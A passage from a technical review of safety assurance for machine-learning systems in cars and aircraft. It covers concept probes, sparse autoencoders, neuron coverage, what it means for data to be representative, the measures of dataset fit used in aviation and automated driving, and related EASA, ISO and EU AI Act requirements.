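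The results also depend on the choice of example images. For a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues trained probes for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. The probes were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Probes for irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80–90%. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept activation vectors* that someone could manipulate a CAV through the choice of negative examples. In a test in *GCAV* (2025), subtle changes to the positive examples for the concept "dotted" raised its TCAV score in one layer from 0.52 to 0.96.

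For a safety case, engineers would therefore have to fix the layers, the example images and the number of runs before seeing any scores. Otherwise they could choose the set-up that gives the most reassuring result, even without meaning to.

### Correlation mistaken for use

A stable and accurate probe may still detect something other than the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* by training probes on the mistakes of other probes. For example, they trained a normal probe for "horse" and collected 50 images without a horse that it wrongly classified as having one. They then trained a second probe with those images as its "horse" examples, so none of its training images contained a horse.

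Across 148 concepts, the normal probes were 81% accurate on average, and the probes trained without examples of the concept were 74% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so features that accompany a concept were enough to produce most of the improvement over chance. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Much of the accuracy of a probe for "leg" could likewise come from pavements and kerbs.

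Concepts can also become entangled inside the network. In another of Nicolson and colleagues' experiments, triangles were the only red shapes in the training images. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour wasn't part of the class's definition. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on colour.

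A safety engineer mainly wants to know whether the network uses a concept, and a probe can be wrong about this even when it detects the concept perfectly. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, then tested it on images with the artifact added to a growing share of the melanomas. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the artifact, but the share of total importance that linear probes assigned to it rose to as much as 12%. Two kinds of CAV also gave it a substantial share.

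The proposed alternative, ICON, analyzes all the named concepts together with the correct output. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among them and measures how much is left unexplained. In the same test, it attributed less than 1% of the variance to the artifact in the last two layers. In simulations where the right answer was known, its error in the two layers before the output was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far from exact but lower than the best competing method's 0.52 and 0.39.

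Variance that two concepts share can't be divided uniquely between them. ICON assigns the shared part to whichever concept has the larger weight. This reduces false alarms, but it could hide a concept's real influence when a correlated concept has a stronger one. Like a probe, ICON also misses concepts that the network encodes non-linearly, and it can't identify unlisted concepts.

Probes on language models show the same problem. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to judge from a model's activations whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training reviews, good service usually went with good food. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed only in what they said about the food. In one model, changing the food comments moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although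 the probes were about equally accurate. When food and service were unrelated in the training data, the shift fell to between 2% and 28% for the most accurate probes.

For the pedestrian detector, this suggests that the images with and without legs should contain pavement equally often, and that engineers should test the probe on pictures of pavement without legs. These precautions only address the correlations that engineers think of.

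### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only the concepts engineers choose to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody specified in advance, which would make them useful for discovering missing requirements. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People or another model then name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it.

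*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because rare conditions are often the dangerous ones.

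They also compared autoencoders trained on real language models with versions in which the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting values or some other part was fixed at random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

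If a largely random dictionary scores nearly as well, a good score is little evidence that the features are the ones the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. The features that nearly always reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The features that almost never reappeared responded mostly to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them made little difference.

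Engineers could therefore train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur. That would make the results more repeatable, but a recurring feature can still have the wrong name. Both papers tested language models, so neither shows how well the method would work on a pedestrian detector.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers designed neuron coverage to replace code coverage, which tells engineers almost nothing about a network. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its activation above a threshold t. For a set of tests T,

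coverage = (number of neurons with activation above t for some input in T) / (total number of neurons).

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. It also introduced a tool that searches for inputs on which several networks disagree while trying to activate more neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *DeepXplore* argues that neuron coverage is a much better measure of thorough testing than code coverage. Three networks reached neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the same standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, so the differences came entirely from the networks.

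In other networks, or with a lower threshold, coverage can rise too quickly to be useful. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and adds that faulty behaviour can still appear after coverage is complete. Coverage can rise this quickly even if each neuron fires on only a fifth of all images. If firing is independent from one image to the next, the expected coverage after 25 images is 1 − 0.8²⁵, or 99.6%, even though all 25 could be daytime pictures.

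In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage gives better tests. To raise coverage deliberately, they took existing algorithms that alter inputs to fool a network and added a term that rewards more varied neuron activations. Higher coverage led to fewer detected errors, less natural inputs and network outputs that were spread less evenly over the classes.

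The result undermines the main argument for a coverage target, which is that reaching it makes a test set better at finding faults. The experiment concerns only tests generated to raise coverage, so it doesn't rule out other uses of the measure. For example, an engineer might still learn something from a neuron that no test image activates.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A test can reveal a fault in a line of code only by running that line, but a network's errors usually come from combinations of many neurons, each of which may already have fired in other images. Later researchers proposed a criterion based on the distribution of a whole layer's activations, which *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews. Another approach is to count the operating conditions that the tests include, regardless of which neurons they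 activate.

### From a measurement to a missing requirement

These measurements are most useful when they lead to a test of the network's behaviour. Rane and colleagues examined a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, which was correct 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON indicated that the network's output depended mainly on the person's sex. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The retraining provided the main evidence that the network had relied on sex, but without the ICON measurement the team might not have known which variable to balance.

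Kim and colleagues found something similar in a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The TCAV score for one type of aneurysm was fairly high for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

If "leg" scores high for the pedestrian detector, engineers can collect images of people with hidden legs and count the misses. About 300 independent images without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1% for this group, at 95% confidence. (Concept directions can also serve as building blocks for rules that a program checks automatically.)

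The TCAV score can't replace this count. Two detectors could both score 0.90 for "leg" even though one misses 1% of people with hidden legs and the other misses 30%. If such people make up 2% of encounters, they add 0.02 percentage points to the first detector's overall miss rate and 0.6 points to the second's.

Finding nothing suspicious is even weaker evidence. In a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, ICON found no important shortcut among 30 named concepts, and follow-up tests supported that result. But about 22% of the variance in the network's output remained unexplained. Some of it may reflect concepts encoded non-linearly, and some may come from a concept missing from the list.

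## What does it mean for data to be representative?

People may call a dataset representative because it has the same proportions as a population, because nobody's choices skewed the collection, because it contains every type of case, or because it is good enough for a particular job. Safety engineers usually mean the match of proportions, and they call the inclusion of every type completeness. Researchers and lawmakers use the word less consistently, so an assessor can learn little from it without knowing which population the data represent and in what sense.

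### Four meanings of one word

Around 1900 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær argued that a well-chosen "miniature population" could replace a full census. His critics doubted that anyone could justify conclusions about a whole population from a part of it, as *Sample representation in the social sciences* recounts. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller began a four-paper series on uses of the term "representative sample". According to *Statistics and language*, they found nine common definitions. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) extends their analysis to machine learning.

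A miniature has the same proportions as the population. If a tenth of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen at night and a tenth involve children, then a tenth of the images show night scenes and a tenth show children. Matching each characteristic separately is not enough, because a dataset can have the right share of night scenes and the right share of children without showing a single child at night. But as characteristics are added, there is soon too little data to match every combination. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The team could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures.

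A sample is free of selective forces if nothing favoured some cases over others. This describes how engineers collected the data, not what the sample contains. If a carmaker saves one frame in 1,000 at random from every car in its fleet, the sample may contain no wheelchair users, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely that is. If the carmaker uses footage from volunteers instead, it can trim the collection until day and night have the right shares, but the roads the volunteers drive on may still differ from other drivers' roads in ways that nobody recorded.

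Coverage means that every relevant type appears in the data, in whatever proportions. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to Noah's Ark. A dataset with a hundred images of each combination of weather, light and clothing would cover those conditions well, but foggy images would be as common as sunny ones.

In the last and loosest meaning, data are representative if they are good enough for a particular purpose. Suppose engineers stage 50 pictures of wheelchair users and the detector misses the person in 20 of them. Although the pictures don't mirror any population, they are enough to refute the claim that the detector handles wheelchair users reliably. Engineers could not use them to estimate how often it fails on the road.

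When dataset authors call their data representative, they usually mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. They found the coverage sense in 93 papers and the miniature sense in 25, with some papers using both. Another 12 papers called their data representative without giving a reason. One team said its questions represented all possible time-sensitive information because they came from large Wikipedia passages. A safety engineer who reuses a public dataset therefore can't assume that its proportions match those of any real population, and needs to know how its makers sampled it.

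### Which population?

The operational design domain (ODD) sets the boundaries of the population, but usually not its proportions. SMIRK's ODD, for example, doesn't specify what share of its country roads have bends or what share of the pedestrians are children. Engineers need an operational profile for these proportions. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution.

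A second problem is that the target operational domain (TOD) can include conditions outside the ODD. A dataset that matches SMIRK's ODD perfectly contains no dusk, but a real car would still encounter it. Engineers can exclude dusk when estimating the failure rate within the ODD, but for the safety case they must also show that the system detects when it has left its ODD and responds safely. For that they need data from the TOD, including conditions in which the detector was not meant to work.

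A team can easily make a dataset look more representative by narrowing the ODD. If it has no images of rain, it can exclude rain from the ODD, and the dataset will then match the ODD better. This is legitimate if the car really doesn't operate in the rain. Otherwise there is still a mismatch, but it is now between the ODD and the TOD instead of between the data and the ODD.

Populations also change, so a dataset that matched its population well when it was collected can become a worse match even if the data stay the same. This can happen to a detector's training data if they were collected before electric scooters became common. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trace the question of whether a population is fixed, or is itself the product of a random process, back to a statisticians' congress in 1903.

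### Mirroring use and collecting hazards

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, so data that mirror daily use contain few of them. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 involves a child stepping out from between parked cars, and a detector misses 10% of these children but only 0.5% of other pedestrians. An engineer who can use 10,000 independent test images could match the frequency in daily driving and include 10 such children, or could include 3,000 of them.

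| | Set that mirrors use | Enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| Images of these children | 10 | 3,000 |
| Expected misses among them | 1 | 300 |
| Expected misses among other pedestrians | 50 | 35 |
| Overall miss rate | 0.51% | 3.35% |

The set that mirrors use gives the right overall miss rate but could easily hide the weakness, because there is a 35% chance that the detector finds all ten children. The enriched set clearly exposes the weakness but gives an overall miss rate more than six times too high. Measures of the two properties also conflict. Entropy, a common measure of diversity, is highest when all categories are equally large. Moving a dataset towards equal numbers of day and night images therefore raises its diversity but worsens its match to a profile in which most encounters happen by day.

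Survey statisticians partly remedy this by over-sampling small groups and then weighting the results. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts based on a US national survey that over-sampled black people, Hispanic people and young adults. The analysts then weighted the answers to match the civilian population. The same correction works for the enriched test set, since 0.999 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 10% again gives 0.51%.

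Any error in the profile carries over to the weights. If these children actually made up one encounter in 200, the car would miss five times as many of them as the engineers expected, but its overall miss rate would rise only from 0.51% to 0.55%. An overall failure rate counts every miss equally, so it is a poor indicator of a hazard that is rare and deadly.

Weighting also can't add a type of case that nobody thought to collect. Random sampling can turn up such cases if they aren't too rare. A condition that occurs in one encounter in 1,000 will almost certainly appear in 10,000 random images, but a condition that occurs in one in 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing. Engineers therefore need random data to catch what they have overlooked and targeted data to cover the rare hazards they already know about.

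### Data for training and data for testing

The best data for training a network may not match the data it will meet in use. A network can reach a low average error while doing badly on a condition that makes up a thousandth of its examples, so developers often add more of the rare cases. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls the trade-off between representativeness and coverage necessary, because developers must amplify rare cases for a network to model them correctly. Amplifying them doesn't always help. The project team tried two remedies for unbalanced data on a collision-avoidance network from the ACAS X family, and neither clearly improved its performance on new data.

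Enriched training data can also distort a network's confidence. Suppose half the training images contain a pedestrian but only one frame in 100 does on the road. If the network reports a 90% chance of a pedestrian, and that figure is accurate for the training mix, the real chance on the road is about 8%. An emergency braking system that relies on these scores would brake more often when no pedestrian is there. The scores stay distorted unless developers correct them, which they can do if they know both proportions and the images are otherwise alike.

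Measuring the failure rate requires a random sample from the operational profile, or an enriched sample with known weights. The sample also must not be cleaned up afterwards. An engineer who deletes blurred or ambiguous images as "bad data" introduces a selective force, and if the camera produces such images in use, the measured failure rate will probably be too low.

For rare hazards, engineers need many examples of each one and should report the results for each hazard separately. An average across the hazards is not meaningful, because it depends on how many examples of each the team happened to include. A single test set can serve both purposes only if the engineers record the condition of every image and how they selected it.

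### What standards and laws require

Developers in both industries must justify their data, but the main documents leave them to decide how close a match is enough. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the ISO specification on AI in road vehicles, sets out a life cycle for datasets with its own safety analysis, requirements, verification and validation. Developers have to consider properties including representativeness and completeness. ISO/IEC 5259, a general series on data quality for machine learning, treats representativeness, balance and diversity as separate characteristics. It provides ways to measure them but leaves the target values to the user.

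In aviation, the main guidance is the second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* on artificial intelligence, published in March 2024. Four of its objectives for applicants are directly relevant to this question.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Set quality requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness |
| DM-07 | Verify throughout data management that the data meet these requirements |
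| DM-08 | Confirm that the defined ODD and the datasets are appropriate |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete |

DM-08 is the most demanding of these for representativeness, because an applicant can't satisfy it by matching the data to a badly chosen ODD. None of the objectives sets a numerical threshold. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that regulators give no guidelines on which tools and methods to use for them. There are good reasons not to set the same threshold for speech recognition and collision avoidance, but an applicant who chooses both the measure and the threshold could choose them to make the data look more representative than it is.

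EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA listed only the first in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets and whether the data are representative, but again gives no threshold. A proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

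Industry is writing its own standard, called both ED-324 and ARP6983 because EUROCAE and SAE International are developing it jointly. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a draft of the accompanying volume of supporting information as due in June 2027.

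Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties". These requirements combine coverage, fitness for purpose and something close to a miniature of the population. The Act doesn't acknowledge that these can conflict. For example, an enriched training set is more complete but less like the population, and the Act doesn't specify which matters more.

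According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. Developers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the rules they cover. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, so developers still have no harmonised standard that explains what "sufficiently representative" requires.

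Article 10 doesn't directly bind makers of cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves it to each sector's rules to take its requirements into account. For aviation, EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to that part of the Act.

### What MLEAP found when it tried the methods

MLEAP ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.5 million in EU research funding. The team came from Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), the team found more than 80 methods that might help assess completeness or representativeness and selected about 20 for testing. It tried these first on simple public datasets, then applied the more promising ones to aviation problems, including collision avoidance for drones and the detection of dents and lightning damage on aircraft.

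It is hard to tell whether the data for the drone system, ACAS Xu, are representative, even though they come from a table that is complete by construction. When the team plotted these data in fewer dimensions, they saw regular patterns, but some manoeuvres were far more common than others, so they questioned whether the data were representative. The table has one entry for each grid point, regardless of how often real aircraft meet in that position, so it can't be used to answer their question.

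The team used the same kind of plot to examine the effect of adding altered copies of existing pictures to the damage images. The points became denser but covered a smaller area, which the team interpreted as higher completeness and lower representativeness. However, the project defines a complete dataset as one that covers the whole ODD, so a smaller area should, if anything, indicate lower completeness. The plot is weak evidence for a safety case because specialists can read it in opposite ways.

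Several other methods gave results that were hard to interpret or did not transfer:

- The team compared how much the information content of images varied between classes. A difference might reveal a gap in the data, or just a class that is harder to recognise.
- For speech, they tested four ways of turning recordings into vectors that a program can compare. None captured the meaning of what people said, so the vectors were no help in judging whether the recordings were complete.
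- Measures of how evenly a network spreads its classes internally gave a clear picture for handwritten digits. On aircraft damage, one of them showed no usable boundary between classes.
- Neuron coverage hardly changed when the team added altered images. They concluded that the network had learned nothing from the additions.

The ready-made tool Cleanlab was more immediately useful. It flagged 284 of 3,659 training images of dents as blurry and 143 as near-duplicates, so a human reviewer could start with those. Among the images of lightning damage, it flagged only two near-duplicates and one picture of an unusual size. But the main problem was that there were too few of these images, 28 for training and three for testing, and Cleanlab checks only the images it is given. Even if a detector found the damage in all three test images, this would show with 95% confidence only that it detects more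 than about 37% of lightning strikes, while the project's target was more than 95% of damage.

The consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence whether data is complete and representative, but no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. All the methods were "fuzzy" and needed expert interpretation, though the consortium dismissed few outright and found them helpful for organising an assessment. The methods suited classification systems reasonably well but transcription systems much less.

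The team also looked for mathematical guarantees that a model's test performance would carry over to new data. These gave precise results for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They rest on assumptions about data quality, so they can't replace a check of representativeness. At the closing conference, EASA's staff named data quality and generalisation as the main areas for further research.

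### Approving the whole vehicle instead

For fully automated vehicles, the EU assesses the vehicle more than the data. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, an authority approves the complete driving system. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD), submits a safety assessment and shows that it has a working safety management system. The authority reviews this evidence and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant incidents.

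This route avoids some of the difficulties that MLEAP met. A test of the whole vehicle includes the braking, tracking and backup systems, and it can reveal a dangerous failure whatever the training data. But like other tests, it can't establish a very low death rate. The regulation suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death.

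Monitoring after approval can supply data from the TOD in its true proportions, which is the data developers find hardest to collect beforehand. Incident reports alone don't provide it, because they cover only the times something went wrong. To calculate failure rates, the manufacturer also needs a record of how far its vehicles drove in each condition, and a random sample of uneventful driving to find the misses that caused no accident.

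## How closely does a dataset match the conditions of use?

Engineers can measure the gap between a dataset and an operational profile in at least seven ways. The measures can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders, because each is insensitive to some kinds of mismatch. All the measures depend on the operational profile, which is often an expert's assumption.

### Seven measures on one small table

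Suppose a carmaker knows how often its cars encounter pedestrians at each of four light levels, and has two datasets of 1,000 images each. The figures are invented.

| Light | Profile | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Dusk | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Night with street lighting | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Night without lighting | 5% | 2% | 0% |

Dataset A has too much daylight but includes every condition. Dataset B has better proportions in the first three rows but contains no unlit nights.

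Let π(c) be the share of condition c in the profile, q(c) its share in the dataset, and n the number of images.

- **Total variation distance** is ½ Σ |q(c) − π(c)|. It is the share of images that would have to change condition to produce a perfect match.
- **The chi-squared statistic** is n · Σ (q(c) − π(c))² / π(c). Dividing by π(c) makes a gap of a given size count for more in a rare condition. In the chi-squared test, engineers reject the match if the statistic exceeds a threshold that truly matching data would exceed only 5% of the time.
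- **Cramér's V**, when used to compare data with a fixed profile, is the square root of chi-squared divided by n.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** is Σ π(c) · ln(π(c) / q(c)). It measures how poorly the dataset's proportions would predict conditions drawn from the profile.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares the profile and the dataset with the average of the two, and takes the mean of the two KL values.
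- **The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic** is the largest gap between the cumulative shares, counted here from brightest to darkest. The test of the same name rejects the match if this gap is too large for the sample size.
- **Wasserstein distance** is the average distance the images would have to move to match the profile, counted here in steps of light level.

| Measure | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
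| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Cramér's V | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| KL divergence | 0.035 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.21 steps | 0.15 steps |

Dataset B is the closer match by total variation, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distance, although an engineer could learn nothing from it about unlit nights. Losing five percentage points has the same effect on total variation whether the loss comes from a common condition or removes a rare one entirely. Kolmogorov–Smirnov is least sensitive at the ends of the scale, where both cumulative shares must approach 0 or 1. In dataset A, unlit nights are 60% rarer than they should be, but this creates a gap of only 0.03 between the cumulative shares.

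KL divergence becomes infinite when a condition that occurs in use is missing from the dataset, because q(c) is then zero. Engineers usually avoid this by giving missing conditions a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share they choose. For dataset B, a share of one in a million gives a divergence of 0.49, and one in a billion gives 0.84. Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, but its value is almost the same whether a condition is absent or nearly absent.

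Only the Wasserstein distance accounts for how different two conditions are. If dataset B had its surplus in lit nights instead of daylight, its total variation distance would still be 0.05, but its Wasserstein distance would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. To calculate it, someone has to decide how far apart the conditions are. Here, dusk is as far from daylight as a lit night is from an unlit one, which may not be true for a camera.

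None of the measures accounts for variables missing from the table. The table doesn't include city, for example, so every score would be the same even if all 1,000 images came from one city.

### Pass or fail

European regulators have tried goodness-of-fit tests on data for a learned component. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) describes work with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last, for use in ground maintenance. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared the durations of flight regimes with normal distributions prescribed in the operational design domain (ODD). Its main example was the chi-squared test, alongside Kolmogorov–Smirnov and two related tests.

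ForMuLA found that a statistical test could reject data that looked like a good match, and that changing the significance level could reverse the result. Small or empty bins and a limited dataset made the test less reliable. EASA nevertheless lists the chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests in its guidance among the methods it expects applicants to use for operating parameters.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on the amount of data. With four conditions, a dataset fails if its chi-squared value exceeds 7.8. Dataset A fails with 1,000 images, but with the same proportions and only 100 images it would score 5.3 and pass. A dataset of two million images with shares of 60.2%, 19.9%, 14.9% and 5.0% would score about 37 and fail, although only 0.2% of its images are out of place. A pass can therefore mean either that the data match or that there are too few of them to reveal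 a mismatch, and an applicant could sometimes pass by collecting less data.

### Comparing whole driving scenarios

Researchers on automated driving have mostly used distances between distributions instead of statistical tests. One earlier team compared the speeds and the gaps between vehicles in generated scenarios with those in real traffic, one variable at a time. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* that this can hide a serious mismatch. Both distributions could match those of real traffic even if the generated cars kept short gaps at high speed and long gaps at low speed.

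They instead treat each scenario as a single point. For a car braking ahead, the point has 53 coordinates: the car's acceleration at 50 moments, the duration of the scenario, the initial speed and the initial time gap. The team extracted 1,150 such scenarios from 63 hours of driving by 20 people. They compressed the 53 numbers into a few combinations that capture most of the variation, estimated how those combinations are distributed, and generated 10,000 new scenarios. The Wasserstein distance suits this problem because it can compare two sets of points directly, without estimating the probability density in 53 dimensions.

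Simply copying the recorded scenarios gives a low distance but adds no variety. The team therefore set aside a fifth of the recordings as a test set and added a penalty:

score = W(test, generated) + 0.25 · [W(test, generated) − W(training, generated)].

The term in brackets is large when the generated scenarios are much closer to the training recordings than to the unseen ones. Copying scored 0.967, and scenarios generated from four combinations scored better, at 0.843, although both had about the same plain Wasserstein distance from the test set.

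The score is useful for choosing between generators, but 0.843 has no meaning on its own. It depends on the weights, and the team chose to give the whole acceleration curve as much weight as the speed or the time gap. The driving data used for comparison is also narrow, because all 20 people drove the same vehicle along a prescribed route, mostly on highways. Even a perfect score would show only that the scenarios resemble driving on that route.

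Outside statistics can supply a broader target. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) reports that Langner and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between open-road test data and reference statistics for the operational design domain (ODD). Another team took its reference statistics from maps, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. These separate sources can give the share of wet hours and the share of city roads, but engineers still have to work out how often city roads are wet.

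### The DLR study of collision-avoidance data

In the most detailed attempt in aviation, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) examined simulated flights of both collision-avoidance advisors. Their dataset has 1.97 million rows of values such as altitude, speed and heading. Each flight starts about 55 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and the advised manoeuvre begins at about 30 seconds. The flights came from earlier experiments that were not designed to be representative.

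The DLR team proposes that engineers base the target distribution on the best source available. In order of preference, the sources are real-world data, data from a representative simulation, an assumption with a physical basis, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, engineers should mark the target as undefined. They should record the reason for every choice. For the demonstration, the team used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions to choose a normal distribution for relative altitude and for the aircraft's own vertical speed, and a uniform distribution for everything else.

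They divided most ranges into 100 bins and began with the chi-squared test. It rejected every parameter, even the time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform. The team blamed the large sample and switched to KL divergence and Cramér's V, with these rating bands:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
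| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The bands for V refine a statistical convention for describing effect sizes, and those for KL come from common interpretations of such measures. The team presents both as engineering guidance and has not yet tied them to the safety relevance of each parameter.

| Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V as reported |
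|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| VerticalCAS: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| VerticalCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: range to intruder | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
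| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| HorizontalCAS: intruder speed | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| HorizontalCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Relative altitude shows that data can cover most of the bins and still match the target distribution poorly. The data reach nearly 90% of the bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of zero, while the assumed target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The team concedes that the mismatch is partly due to the target, because realistic encounters do cluster at small differences in altitude. A high KL value can come from bad data or a bad assumption about the target, and the calculation doesn't show which.

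The team proposes testing each parameter in two stages. Engineers first check that every bin contains at least one sample. If so, they check that both KL and V are within the tolerance for that parameter. Four of the eight parameters pass the first stage, and all four are rated excellent on both measures.

The first stage is lenient, since a single row among nearly two million is enough to fill a bin. The team wants to replace it with a minimum number of samples per bin. The test also takes one parameter at a time, so it would miss the kind of mismatch between speeds and gaps that de Gelder and colleagues warned about. (The DLR team counts combinations of parameters in a separate study of completeness.)

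Both measures of time to closest approach match their target simply because each flight is recorded at a fixed rate as that time counts down, which produces about the same number of rows for every second. A single flight would earn an excellent rating, so the match is not evidence that the dataset contains a realistic variety of encounters.

The chi-squared test also requires independent rows, and rows from the same flight are not independent. A countdown's values are spread more evenly across the bins than a random sample would be. An intruder's speed may hardly change during a flight, so its values fall in a few bins. This dependence, along with the sample size, makes the test's p-values unreliable in both cases.

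Dependence between rows also affects V. When n independent rows are drawn from the target distribution, chi-squared averages k − 1 for k bins, so V is around √((k − 1)/n) by chance alone. Suppose each flight supplied 1,000 rows, which would make about 2,000 flights. For a parameter that stays constant during a flight, the effective n is then 2,000. With 100 bins, V would be about 0.22, in the moderate band, even if the flights were drawn from the target distribution.

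### Why the reported values of V don't add up

The reported values of V can't come from the paper's formula, given above. The checks below are not part of the DLR study.

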